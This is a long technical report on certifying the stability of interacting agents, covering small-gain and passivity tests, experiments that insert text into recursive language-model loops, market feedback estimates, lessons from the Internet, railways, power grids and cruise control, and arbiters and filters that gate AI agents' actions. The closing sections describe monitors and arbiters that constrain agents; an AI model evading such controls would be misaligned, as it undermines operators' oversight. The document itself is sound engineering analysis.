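Testers can measure how an opaque agent responds to particular inputs. But the small-gain theorem requires a limit on the agent's response to every possible input, and passivity must also hold for every input. No finite number of tests can establish either property without extra assumptions, which may be reasonable for a water tank but are hard to defend for an agent that runs on a language model.

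### What to measure

Suppose a purchasing agent buys parts from a supplier's pricing agent. When the quoted price rises by $1, the purchasing agent offers 30 cents more per part and orders 10 extra parts in case the price keeps rising. The pricing agent raises its price by 50 cents for each extra dollar offered and by 10 cents for each extra part ordered.

Testers who record only the offers will find a loop gain of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, and conclude that the loop is very stable. But the extra orders add 10 × 0.1, or 1, so the true gain is 1.15 and the price runs away. Testers who also record the orders can still get 0.15 if they test with 50-cent rises and the purchasing agent stocks up only after a rise of at least $1. The scale can also change the result, as it did for the booksellers.

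Text has no obvious scale for measuring the size of a change. "Pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice" differ by one word but have opposite effects, while a complete rewrite may change nothing that matters. Suppose someone puts one wrong word into a page, and a reviewing agent corrects it but also changes 200 other words without altering their meaning. The agent's gain is 200 if we count changed words, but zero if we count false statements. The second measure is more useful, but it requires somebody to know which statements are false.

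Testers can avoid part of this problem by measuring actions, such as money spent or messages sent. But an error can pass between agents many times before it changes any action.

### Why tests give only a lower bound

The basic experiment is to disturb an agent's input and divide the size of the resulting change in output by the size of the disturbance. The gain is the largest such ratio, so a measured ratio of 1.8 proves that the gain is at least 1.8, but a thousand ratios below 0.5 don't prove that it is below 1.

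If an agent responds in proportion to its input, and always in the same way, testers can search efficiently for the input it amplifies most. *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties* (Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer, 2019) describes one such method, in which each test's input is the previous test's output played backwards in time. Patterns that the agent amplifies strongly make up more of the input each time, so the ratio of output size to input size rises toward the gain from almost any starting input.

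The agent that responds to a one-round $1 rise by keeping its own price 40 cents higher for five rounds has a gain of 2, and it shows why the search is worthwhile. The table's figures use energy as the measure of signal size and assume that each recording runs until the response ends. The last column is for a partner with a gain of 0.6.

| Test | Output size divided by input size | Implied loop gain |
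|---|---|---|
| 1: a $1 rise lasting one round | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 2: output of test 1, reversed | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| 3: output of test 2, reversed | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 4: output of test 3, reversed | 1.87 | 1.12 |

Someone who stopped after the second test would think that the pair had just passed.

Tests of passivity are one-sided in the same way. If an agent starts from rest and the products of its inputs and outputs have a negative sum, it isn't passive, but positive sums in any number of tests don't prove that it is. Koch and her co-authors search for the agent's shortage of passivity, measured against its squared outputs, using three experiments for each step.

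Both searches depend on the agent being linear. If an agent does nothing unusual until a loss limit triggers heavy selling, either search may keep refining small inputs and never reach the limit.

### Assumptions that turn samples into guarantees

One short recording is enough to measure an agent's gain if testers make strong enough assumptions about it. Suppose they know that each round the agent keeps a fraction a of its last output and adds b times its latest input. They raise the input by 1 for one round, and the output goes to 0.5 and then 0.4. So b is 0.5, a is 0.8, and the gain is b/(1 − a), or 2.5. No ratio in the recording is close to 2.5, so testers can calculate the gain only because they know the form of the rule.

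*One-Shot Verification of Dissipativity Properties From Input-Output Data* (Romer, Berberich and colleagues, 2019) helped establish a way to check gain and passivity from recorded inputs and outputs, without first building a model of the system. It works because, for a linear system whose behaviour doesn't change over time, every other possible recording can be made by combining pieces of one sufficiently varied recording. For a system with one input and five internal quantities that testers can record, the input sequence needs at least 11 steps to guarantee enough variety.

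Noise weakens the guarantee. Suppose a random error of up to 0.02 affects the example agent's output each round. Then b could be between 0.48 and 0.52 and a between 0.76 and 0.84, so the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 3.25. A safe certificate has to use the upper bound, 3.25. With a partner whose gain is 0.35, the best estimate of the loop gain is 0.88, but the pair fails certification because the upper bound is 1.14.

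*Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data* (Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer, 2020) applies this logic to linear systems in general. The method checks that every system consistent with the noisy data has the required property. Its guarantee holds over any length of time, whereas many earlier methods covered only a fixed period. The paper tests the method on data from a real two-tank water system. Testers who can see only inputs and outputs also need an upper limit on how many past steps are needed to determine the system's internal state. A language-model agent's internal state, however, includes its whole conversation, and its responses are not linear.

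For nonlinear systems, testers can assume a limit on how sharply the response changes as the input changes. In a survey of such methods, Sivaranjani and colleagues describe one that combines such a limit with repeated experiments. Suppose an agent's response is half of the input in tests at $1 and $2, and testers know that the response never changes by more than $2 per dollar of input. For some input between $1 and $2, the response could still be as much as 1.08 times the input. Testing every 10 cents lowers that maximum to 0.59. But signals last for many rounds, and with 11 possible values in each of ten rounds, there are about 26 billion different inputs to test.

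Lavaei and Angeli (2025), in *From Dissipativity Property to Data-Driven GAS Certificate of Degree-One Homogeneous Networks*, reduce the work by collecting data on each part of a network separately, so the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parts. Their method requires measuring every part's state, but not knowing how the parts are connected. It also assumes that doubling a part's state and inputs exactly doubles its next state, so tests with states and inputs of one size cover all sizes. A trading agent with a position limit breaks this assumption when it reaches the limit.

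Random testing needs fewer assumptions but gives a weaker guarantee. If 300 randomly chosen inputs all give ratios below 0.8, testers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such inputs would give a ratio of 0.8 or more. Even a 1% failure rate matters over thousands of messages, and the other agents' messages may not resemble the test inputs.

### Disturbing a language model that reads its own output

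Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to redirect a loop. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, each time seeing only the latest 12,000 characters. At a set step, Kaplanski inserted a passage from a different loop of the same kind. Each disturbed run had an undisturbed twin with the same starting text. A program then sorted the texts into 12 clusters by similarity of content. There were 200 runs at each dose:

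| Inserted tokens | Ended in a different cluster from its twin | Excess over undisturbed pairs | Changed cluster at once and ended in the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 7 points | 4% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 points | 7% |
| 120 | 63% | 28 points | 9% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 points | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 points | 16% |

A disturbance of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, was enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from their twins. However, two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, only because the model's word choice is partly random. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. Of these, 32 ended in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended in a third.

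The results also depend on how the clusters are drawn. At 400 tokens, the 16% in the last column falls to 10% with four clusters and rises to 39.5% with a different sorting method. Kaplanski warns against reading the clusters as attractors in the classical sense, meaning states that a system provably returns to after small disturbances. The clusters show where the texts ended up on one measure of similarity, and they don't show whether a text is true.

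The switching rate also depends on how the inserted text enters the loop. In loops where each output replaced the previous text, almost every run switched cluster, but only because the inserted passage became the entire text. When the model saw the passage once and its reply became the next text, 12–32% of runs switched.

A gain calculated from the table would be unreliable. The excess per token is about 0.34 percentage points at 20 tokens and 0.08 at 400, but the excess at 20 tokens could be due to chance, so these figures don't establish that the loop is most sensitive to small disturbances. Reliably detecting an excess of one point would take roughly 36,000 disturbed runs and as many undisturbed ones. Tokens are also a poor measure of a disturbance's size, since off-topic text of the same length had little or no effect.

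### Computing the response from a model's weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can avoid the randomness. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and normally a program picks one. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, feeds back the average of these lists, weighted by probability. Nothing is random and the loop is smooth, so Jones can calculate exactly how a tiny change in the input affects the output:

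response = (1/T) × (spread of the likely next tokens) × (response of the network)

T is the temperature, and the spread is the covariance of the tokens' vectors under the model's probabilities. When one token is far more probable than the others, the spread almost vanishes and the loop absorbs small changes. When two tokens are nearly tied and the temperature is low, the response grows in proportion to 1/T. A gain measured where one token dominates could therefore be far too low for places where two are nearly tied.

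Jones also added a fixed push to the model's internal state and varied both its strength and the temperature. In one detailed scan of a small Qwen model, about 30% of settings were chaotic, meaning tiny differences grew over time. In most of the rest, the model settled into repeating a short text. Even in the chaotic settings, the differences can't grow without limit, because an average of the lists of numbers that represent tokens stays within the range of those lists.

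These calculations describe one model with a fixed prompt and a single fed-back position. Jones notes that ordinary generation, with randomly chosen words and a growing text, is a different system. The method also doesn't work on an agent whose developer keeps the weights private.

### Estimating feedback from market records

When nobody can experiment on a system, its records may still contain signs of feedback. The *Hawkes process*, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks, treats each event as something that can trigger more:

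rate of events now = outside rate + sum of φ(time since each past event)

The function φ describes how much a past event raises the current rate of events. The area under φ is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of events, such as trades or price changes, that one event directly triggers. n plays the same role as the multiplier m in the price loop. If n is below 1, an outside event leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) events, including itself.

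In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette applied the model to price changes in E-mini futures between 1998 and 2010. They estimated n in windows of 10 to 30 minutes and found that it rose over the period. Growth in trading activity didn't explain the rise. In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud used longer periods and a φ that fades more slowly, and found instead that n had been stable all along, at about 1.

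The length of the window could explain part of the difference. If a price change triggers another an hour later, a 30-minute window treats the second as an outside event. As automated trading grew faster, more reactions may have fallen inside the window.

A simpler estimate doesn't require choosing a form for φ. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, calculate n from how much the number of events varies between long periods:

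n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

If events are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the variance equals the mean and n is zero. With a mean of 100 and a variance of 10,000, n is 0.9.

The main objection is that changing market conditions can produce the same pattern. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) points out that n equals the share of events triggered from within when n is below 1 and the rate of outside events is constant. Real markets have quiet and busy periods. Suppose no trade ever triggers another, but half of all hours average 50 trades and the other half 150. The hourly count then has a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,600, so the formula gives an n of 0.80 for a market with no feedback. Estimates close to 1 therefore don't show that a market is close to instability.

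Even a correct n doesn't measure the loop gain of prices, because it counts events without their direction. A trader who buys after every fall triggers more trades and raises n while calming the price. The estimate also covers the whole market, so it can't provide a gain matrix for individual agents. If developers of AI agents logged what each message was answering, they could count the replies directly instead of inferring them from timing.

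### When a certificate expires

A measurement describes an agent with a particular model, prompt, memory and set of partners. Suppose two agents have gains of 0.8 and 1.1, so their loop gain is 0.88. If an update raises the first agent's gain to 0.92, the loop gain becomes 1.01 and the certificate is no longer valid, even though the second agent hasn't changed. The second agent's developer might not know about the update.

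Small changes in the set-up can have large effects on measured results. In Kaplanski's experiment, giving the same model its full history instead of the last 12,000 characters raised the share of runs that left their original cluster and were outside it at the end. After a 400-token insertion, the share was about 36% with limited memory and about 50% with full history. After a 1,500-token insertion with full history, it was at least 75%. In Jones's scan, small changes in temperature or in the internal push moved the loop between repetition and chaos. Changing only how the computer grouped requests for processing altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 repeating loops.

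An agent's behaviour can also drift from what was certified without an update. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* notes that memory can cause drift if it accumulates without limit, even if the agent's tools and goals stay the same. New partners can also make the certificate invalid, because they change the agent's inputs. A gain measured for price changes of up to $5 doesn't show how the agent will respond to a partner that makes changes of $50. A new agent can also destabilise a group, as the tenth pricing agent did.

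Frequent retesting takes many runs. Kaplanski's main experiment needed 1,800 to cover one model, one instruction and one kind of inserted text. Certifying that an agent's gain stays below an agreed limit, with some margin, would require less retesting, because updates that keep the gain below the limit wouldn't affect the other agents' certificates. Somebody would still have to check each update against the limit.

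### Safe groups that no test can approve

Companies are unlikely to give a central checker everything they know about their agents, so each would probably report only a few numbers. Peng and Liu (2026), in *Information-Induced Conservatism Frontier of Distributed Stability Certificates*, prove that such limited reporting can by itself make it impossible to approve a stable system. If a stable system and an unstable one produce the same report, any test that never approves an unstable system has to reject both. Better mathematics can't help, because the report doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two systems apart.

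In one example, four units form a ring, and each reacts with a lag to how far it differs from its two neighbours. Two of the units react 2.75 times as strongly as the others. The ring is stable if a number calculated from the reaction strengths and the connections is below 8. That number is 7.5 when the two stronger units are on opposite sides of the ring and 8.73 when they are next to each other.

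A checker might receive a complete description of every unit and all the eigenvalues of the network's connections. This report is identical for both rings because it omits where the strong units sit. Their position can matter much more in a star-shaped network. By Peng and Liu's formulas, if one of five units is three times as strong as the others, moving it from the edge to the hub raises the critical number from 5.7 to 13. Their main applications are power grids, but groups of AI agents with a coordinator have the same star shape.

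Passivity reports can lose information in a similar way. Suppose an agent has a passivity shortage of 1 in its response to prices and a surplus of 5 in its response to quantities, and the two responses don't affect each other. The rest of the system has a surplus of 2 for prices and a shortage of 3 for quantities. The sums are 1 and 2, so the group is stable. But if the agent reports only its worst figure, −1, the checker has to allow for −1 on quantities, where the sum would be −4. Reporting both −1 and 5 without matching them to prices and quantities doesn't help. Peng and Liu prove that, in general, extra figures without their directions don't improve the best possible certificate.

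In other cases the test is at fault. *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) offers a single inequality for a group of generative AI agents:

coupling strength < self-correction rate / |λ|

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the influence table after averaging each pair's influence in the two directions. An unstable group never passes this test, but a stable one can fail when influence is lopsided. For example, two agents joined by a one-way link are stable however strong the link is, but averaging turns it into two links of half the strength, so the pair fails once the influence reaches twice the self-correction rate. The benefit of this strictness is that disturbances in a linear group that passes can't grow even temporarily, which one-way links can otherwise allow.

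When a group fails because the report is too short, Peng and Liu suggest that the checker multiply the uncertainty in each unreported quantity by how strongly the stability margin depends on it, then ask first for the quantity with the largest product. Suppose one link's strength is uncertain by 0.05 and each unit of strength reduces the margin by 2, giving a product of 0.1. Another link's strength is uncertain by 0.2, but each unit reduces the margin by only 0.1, giving a product of 0.02. The checker should ask about the first link, even though the second is more uncertain.

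## How have other industries made independently built machines stable together?

Computers that send data over the Internet, locomotives and power converters come from many makers who rarely see each other's designs. Engineers have still made them work together stably, and on the Internet they did so without an authority to enforce a rule. Car makers faced a similar problem with adaptive cruise control, but nobody required them to solve it.

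### The Internet's collapse in 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) blamed much of this on senders' timers. If a sender gets no acknowledgement of a packet in time, it sends the packet again. On a busy network, packets wait in queues and acknowledgements come late, so senders resend packets that are merely delayed. The copies lengthen the queues, which delays more packets. The standard timer settings worked only up to about 30% load.

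Jacobson's model of a congested network is a feedback loop:

load now = N + γ × load one interval ago

N is new traffic, and γ is the fraction of the previous load that remains in the queues or that senders add by resending. If γ is above 1, the queues grow exponentially.

Besides better timers, Jacobson gave senders two rules, each three lines of code, for adjusting their *window*, the amount of data they allow in transit at once. Under the first, a sender halves its window after losing a packet, because damage in transit was rare and a loss almost always meant that a queue had overflowed. Otherwise, it enlarges the window by about one packet per round trip. The second rule, slow-start, starts each new connection with a single packet and doubles the window every round trip.

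Slow-start spread without a regulator partly because it helped whoever installed it. In one test without slow-start, a connection used only 7 of the 20 kilobytes per second available and sent some of its data five times. With slow-start, it averaged 16 over the first ten seconds, and most of the shortfall came from the slow start itself. The network's equipment didn't have to change, since it already dropped packets when its queues were full. A rival scheme needed a new bit in every packet header and changes to every gateway. Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels also put their code into Berkeley's version of Unix, so many users would have got it with their operating system.

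Halving the window is less obviously in a sender's interest, because other senders get the capacity it gives up. Suppose ten senders share a link that carries 10 megabits per second. If all follow Jacobson's rules, each gets about 1. If one ignores losses and keeps sending 8, the other nine share 2, or about 0.22 each. If two keep sending 6 each, the link must drop at least a sixth of their packets, even if the others send nothing. No one checks whether senders comply, so the arrangement works only while most traffic follows the rules.

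The choice of signal can create a similar problem. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes TCP Vegas, a 1994 scheme that treats growing delay as an early warning of congestion. A sender that slows down when delay grows may lose capacity to one that waits until packets are lost.

### Scaling each sender's response to its own delay

Jacobson recommended the one-packet increase "without justification", and a general stability theory came later. In 2001, Fernando Paganini, John Doyle and Steven Low proposed a rule that each sender can follow without knowing who else is on the network. The simplest case has one sender and one full link. Let q be how far the waiting time in the queue is above normal, and τ the sender's round-trip delay. The sender cuts its rate by a fraction α/τ for each second of extra waiting. The queue then follows

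rate of change of q = −(α/τ) × (q, one delay τ ago)

Swings in this equation die out for any τ if α is between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). With α at 1, a sender with a 0.05-second round trip cuts its rate by 2% for each extra millisecond of waiting, and a sender with a 0.2-second round trip cuts its rate by 0.5%. If the slower sender also cut by 2%, its α would be 4 and the swings in the queue would keep growing.

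When many senders share the link, each contributes to the loop in proportion to its share of the traffic. The shares always add up to 1, so extra senders don't increase the total response the way extra agents did among the 11 pricing agents. A sender whose path crosses several congested links also divides its response by the number of those links. The proof covers small disturbances around a resting point, for any number of senders and any fixed delays.

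John Wen and Murat Arcak showed in 2004 that several earlier stability results for such networks were cases of passivity. The storage terms cancel because each sender receives the sum of the signals from its links, and each link carries the sum of its senders' rates. Suppose sender A uses links 1 and 2 at a rate of 3, sender B uses only link 2 at a rate of 4, and the links' congestion signals are 2 and 5. A receives a total signal of 7 and B receives 5, so multiplying each sender's signal by its rate gives 21 + 20, or 41. Multiplying each link's signal by the total rate it carries gives 2 × 3 + 5 × 7, also 41. The senders' side therefore takes in the same amount that the links' side gives out. This holds exactly only without delay, which is why the 2001 rule has to weaken the response of distant senders.

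The Internet's survival is good evidence that backing off under congestion works. It is much weaker evidence for this theorem, because most senders never adopted the 2001 rule.

### Swiss locomotives that fed their own disturbance

In April 1995, Re 450 locomotives on Zurich's suburban railway shut down simultaneously, and in September Re 450s and Re 460s did the same across Switzerland. *Resonanzproblematik im SBB Energienetz* (Aeberhard, Vollenwyder and colleagues, 2012), a report by Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), explains the cause. To draw a smooth current, the locomotives' electronics copied any distortion in the supply voltage, but the digital controllers made the copy slightly late. At some frequencies the copy was so far out of step that the locomotive pushed energy into the network instead of absorbing it. If the network also resonated at that frequency, a small ripple in the voltage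 caused a current that enlarged the ripple, which kept growing until protective switches activated.

Both the number and the mix of locomotives mattered. A few similar locomotives had run since before 1990 without trouble, and the problem appeared only when SBB put large numbers of the new types into service. *Harmonic Modeling of the Motor Side of an Inverter Locomotive* (Sandberg and Möllerstedt, 2000) reports that many older locomotives, which normally damped the resonance, were out of service at the time of the incident. Without the older locomotives, nothing offset the energy that the new ones fed back. The toy market became unstable in a similar way once the strong buyer stopped trading.

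SBB first had the locomotives' control software retuned. This was good enough until a 30-kilometre cable through the new Lötschberg Base Tunnel lowered the frequency at which the network resonates. The cable had this effect because cables store far more charge than overhead lines. In 2012 they made up 3.5% of the length of SBB's main 132-kilovolt network and over half of its capacitance.

SBB installed 12 damping units beside the line for 5 million Swiss francs instead of modifying the locomotives again. Making the more than 230 old locomotives fully passive would have meant replacing their control systems, which Aeberhard and colleagues estimated would cost hundreds of millions. Each damping unit offsets one Re 460, and two of the 12 are spares. Nine of them waste about 394 megawatt-hours a year. The units aren't a general solution because installing enough of them to cover the whole country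 would itself lower the resonance frequency.

For new vehicles, SBB divided the responsibility at 103 hertz (cycles per second). The railway keeps its network free of resonances below that frequency, and vehicles must be passive above it. Manufacturers prove that a new type is passive by measuring it during testing, because simulations had not always been reliable enough. Some types fail at first and need new software.

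### The European railway standard

The same division now appears in a European standard, EN 50388-2, which the standards body CENELEC approved in February 2025. *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2025), the edition published by Slovenia's standards institute, SIST, requires that "All controlled elements are passive for all frequencies > fL." Controlled elements are mainly the power converters on trains and in supply stations, and fL is a limit frequency. The standard also requires the network's lowest resonance to lie above fL. In most cases a manufacturer must measure how a train's current responds to small voltage changes at each frequency.

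The December 2023 draft, SIST's *Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (2024), sets fL at 87 Hz for railways supplied at 16.7 Hz and at 300 Hz for those supplied at 50 Hz. Both are the fifth multiple of the supply frequency plus a tolerance. A railway may choose a higher limit if it can justify one, such as 103 Hz where signalling equipment uses 100 Hz. Bane NOR's *Requirements on rolling stock in Norway and Sweden regarding EMC* sets fL at 90 Hz for those two countries.

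The rule applies only above fL because trains sometimes have to counteract distortion at lower frequencies, which can make them feed energy back. According to a railway patent published by the European Patent Office, converters that were passive at every frequency above the supply frequency would perform substantially worse. Roughly, the standard relies on trains being passive above fL and on the network not resonating below it.

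The draft defines a passive element as one that doesn't bring energy into the system at a given frequency, and the definition covers only small signals. This is a weaker property than the passivity in the theorem, which has to hold for every input. Slow swings in power are a separate hazard with their own test, in which the manufacturer shows stable operation in set scenarios. The rotating machines that supply the railway in Norway and Sweden, for instance, have a poorly damped oscillation at about 1.6 Hz.

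The standard is also less binding than the quoted sentence suggests. According to the scope published by NEK (2025), Norway's electrotechnical standards body, the standard doesn't apply to trains already in service, and a manufacturer may still use a different approval process. National standards that conflict with it can remain until March 2028.

### Power grids with many converters

Solar farms, wind farms, batteries and data centres connect to the grid through electronic converters. Huang and colleagues report that interactions between converters and the grid have frequently caused oscillations in wind farms and data centres. Grid operators can often reproduce these oscillations in a detailed simulation, but they are largely unable to predict them because the full system is too large to analyse and manufacturers don't share their models.

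Grid rules have therefore begun to set conditions for each device. These apply to *grid-forming* converters, which help set the grid's voltage and frequency instead of just following them:

| Organisation | Frequencies at which the converter should be passive |
|---|---|
| NERC, North America's grid reliability body | 0–300 Hz |
| Fingrid, Finland's grid operator | 0–47 Hz and 53–250 Hz |
| UNIFI, a US consortium | About 4–40 Hz, with low gain from 10 to 40 Hz |

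Fingrid's rule doesn't cover frequencies near 50 Hz, the frequency of Finland's grid. Huang and colleagues cite a demonstration that a typical grid-forming converter isn't passive there. Part of the difficulty is that devices that hold their power steady respond to slow voltage changes in the wrong direction. A device that draws 1,000 watts takes 10 amps at 100 volts. If the voltage falls to 95, it takes about 10.5 amps, which tends to pull the voltage down further. In an alternating supply, these slow changes appear close to the supply frequency. Requiring passivity at every frequency would exclude devices that do what their owners bought them for, even where the network has enough damping to compensate.

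Newer certificates use that damping. At any one frequency, a passive device's response can lead or lag its input by at most 90 degrees. Stability requires the devices' lag and the network's lag to total less than 180 degrees. If the network lags by at most 60 degrees at some frequency, a device could lag by nearly 120 there and still be safe. At frequencies where the phases don't meet this condition, a limit on gain can keep the system stable instead. Engineers can avoid the earlier difficulty, that phase limits don't combine simply along a chain of systems, by treating all the devices as one side of a single loop and the network as the other.

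*Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) splits the stability check into two steps. First, each device's owner proves that the device satisfies a small table of numbers, which limits how changes in its voltage and current can add to or drain an energy-like quantity. A distributed calculation then checks whether the tables are compatible across the network, without anyone revealing a device's model. Each table records direction, so it avoids some of the information loss that Peng and Liu found in reports with a single worst-case figure.

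The certificate concerns rates of change, not distance from one resting point, so it stays valid as the grid's operating conditions shift within a range fixed in advance. The evidence for it so far is mathematical proofs, along with simulations of test grids with up to 118 connection points. The rules in the table are simpler and cruder, but they are written for equipment that companies actually connect to the grid.

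### Cruise control that enlarges the braking ahead

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance or time behind the one in front. George Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers, over more than 1,200 miles of driving. They fitted an equation to each car's behaviour and found that all seven amplified at least some of the speed changes of the car ahead. They confirmed this for one model on the road, using a line of identical cars. A slowdown of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 miles per hour by the last car, whose system then switched itself off. If each car enlarged the slowdown by 20%, it would take about eight cars to grow that much.

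The car ahead doesn't react to the car behind, so the line is a one-way chain, which passes the small-gain test at any gain. A useful rule would have to be stricter than stability and require each car to pass on speed changes without enlarging them at any frequency, a property called *string stability*.

A simple model shows how much such a rule would reduce road capacity. Suppose a car sets its speed to the distance to the car ahead divided by a chosen time gap, h, but measures that distance with a delay of τ seconds. If the car ahead drives at constant speed, the follower's speed settles when h is more than about 0.64τ. To avoid amplifying any change in the leader's speed, h must be at least 2τ. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, a car with a one-second gap is therefore stable in a test behind a steady leader but amplifies speed changes in traffic. Raising the gap to 1.6 seconds prevents this,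 but a lane of five-metre cars at 30 metres per second then carries about 2,000 cars an hour instead of 3,100.

A string-stable car mostly benefits the drivers behind it, whereas slow-start benefited the sender that used it. Other cars cut in front of a driver who keeps the longer gap, and a manufacturer that offers it gets complaints. It therefore isn't surprising that seven systems went on sale without string stability when no rule required it. The test covered 2018 cars and can't show how later ones behave.

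### What AI agents lack

| | Signal | Are the connections known? | Who can refuse entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet senders | Lost packets, delay | Yes, shared links | Nobody |
| Trains | Voltage, current | Yes, the railway can model its network | The railway or its regulator |
| Grid converters | Voltage, current | Yes, to the grid operator | The grid operator |
| Cruise control | Distance, speed | Yes, each car follows the one ahead | Vehicle regulators, who set no such condition |
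| Trading agents | Price, quantity | Partly, through the shared price | The exchange |
| Language-model agents from different companies | Mostly text | Rarely | Often nobody |

Cruise control had a physical signal, the simplest possible connections and regulators who could have kept a car off the road, but none of that helped without a stability condition to enforce. The Internet became stable without a gatekeeper because part of the remedy benefited whoever adopted it and the rest came bundled with that part. A stability rule for AI agents would need either someone to impose it or a similar benefit for those who follow it, and damping often offers them no such benefit. For example, a trader who buys during a crash takes a risk that mainly benefits everyone else.

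Trading agents most closely resemble the successful cases. They share a price, they trade in one place, and an exchange can refuse them access. But markets depend on other traders to damp swings, and those traders can leave. In railway and grid networks, the cables and transformers provide damping by losing energy, so engineers can concentrate on the machines that people connect to them.

Language-model agents that deal with each other across companies are worse off on all three counts. Their messages lack the matched inputs and outputs that passivity requires. An agent may also deal with different partners every day, in which case nobody can work out the gain matrix in advance.

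AI agents are also harder to test than trains. SBB can measure one Re 460 locomotive and predict how the others will respond, because they have the same hardware and software. Copies of one language model differ in their prompts and memories, so testing one may not predict how the others respond. An AI agent's developer may also update it unannounced, while the draft railway standard treats a train with modified software as a new element if the change could affect the power supply, and its owner then has to show again that it complies.

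## Can stability conditions be enforced on AI agents in deployment?

Operators can enforce a stability condition by building it into each agent, checking each action when it reaches the shared state, or restricting which agents may influence which others.

Stability conditions inside the agent are the hardest for outsiders to rely on. For example, the stability budget in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* limits adaptation and switching, and assumes that the designers fix the available tools and strategies before deployment. Another company can't easily check any of this, and an update can undo it. Checks at the shared state are more practical because they work even on agents that nobody can inspect, but there is still little evidence that they stop unstable feedback.

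### How common limits change a loop

A rate limit restricts how often an agent acts, and a cap on change restricts how much it can change at once. A waiting time blocks further changes to a quantity for a set period after each change. A dead zone blocks changes too small to matter.

The shared budget from earlier shows how differently these limits work. One fixed-rule agent reports the overspend a step late, and another corrects by 1.5 times the reported amount:

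| Limit on the correcting agent | Overspend at each step |
|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and growing |
| Corrects by at most 5 at a time | 10, 10, 5, 0, −5, −5, 0, 5, 5, 0, and so on forever |
| Waits a step after each correction | 10, 10, −5, −5, 2.5, 2.5, −1.25, and shrinking |
| Ignores reported errors below 2 | 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, and growing |

The cap on change limits the size of the swing but doesn't stop it. It lowers the gain only for large errors, so even an overspend of 1 grows until it swings between about 5 and −5.

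The waiting time works because the agent sees the result of one correction before making the next, which removes the effect of the delay. It doesn't help an agent that responds too strongly even to current information. If the agent corrected by 2.5 times the overspend, the error would still go from 10 to −15 to 22.5. The Amazon booksellers' programs each responded to the other's latest price, and their prices still rose out of control.

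A dead zone makes the gain zero for small errors. An overspend of 1 would stay at 1, but an overspend of 10 would still grow. Combined with the waiting time, the dead zone would stop the corrections once the error reached −1.25, and that error would remain.

Rate limits mostly delay instability. Weekly repricing would have slowed the booksellers' price spiral but not stopped it. A rate limit lowers the gain only once an agent reaches the limit. For example, an agent that sends three messages for each one it receives, up to 12 a minute, has a gain of 3 until it receives more than four messages a minute.

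*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a related rule for agents in company IT systems. The system would switch operating mode only when doing so brings a minimum improvement. With eight modes and a minimum improvement of 10%, the paper estimates that the system would stay in each mode for about 12 seconds on average. It presents this figure as an order of magnitude, not a proof of stability.

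*Large Language Models in the Loop* describes filters and monitors for agents that run on language models. The filters limit the effect of a model's error before it reaches the rest of the system, and the monitors block actions that break preset rules. The model itself has no bound on its error, but a filter can impose one. As with any cap, small errors can still grow up to the limit.

### Two agents and one radio cell

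Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, tested several of these limits together on a 5G mobile cell. They used real network software but simulated the radio link, and the two agents followed fixed rules. The cell divided its 51 resource blocks, which are units of radio capacity, between two *slices*, each reserved for one kind of traffic. The first was supposed to keep delays at or below 18 milliseconds, and the second to deliver at least 8 megabits per second.

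A service agent raised the first slice's quota by two blocks whenever that slice's delay was too long, and raised the second slice's quota by the same amount whenever that slice was too slow. An efficiency agent lowered the cap on the total by two blocks whenever less than 72% of it was in use. When the quotas added up to more than the cap, the network scaled them all down.

These rules can form a loop between the two agents, neither of which can see the other. A larger quota leaves more capacity unused, so the efficiency agent lowers the cap. The lower cap constrains the first slice and increases its delay, so the service agent asks for an even larger quota.

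Natanzi and Tang's remedy, AURA, is an *arbiter*, a program that every proposed action has to pass through. It accepts a proposal only if:

- the quotas fit under the cap, and the first slice keeps a minimum quota
- nobody has changed the same quantity in the last 8 seconds
- the change is at least one block.

If proposals conflict, restoring service takes priority over throughput, and throughput over efficiency. The 8 seconds is slightly longer than the estimated loop delay of 7 seconds, which includes the 5 seconds between an agent's decisions.

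Each run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavier traffic on the first slice. Natanzi and Tang did five runs in each of four set-ups. The swings in the table are averages that leave out the first 40 seconds:

| | No agents | Service agent only | Both agents | Both agents and the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in first slice's quota, in blocks | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Swing in the cap, in blocks | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
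| First slice missed its delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Second slice missed its speed target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

### What did the arbiter fix?

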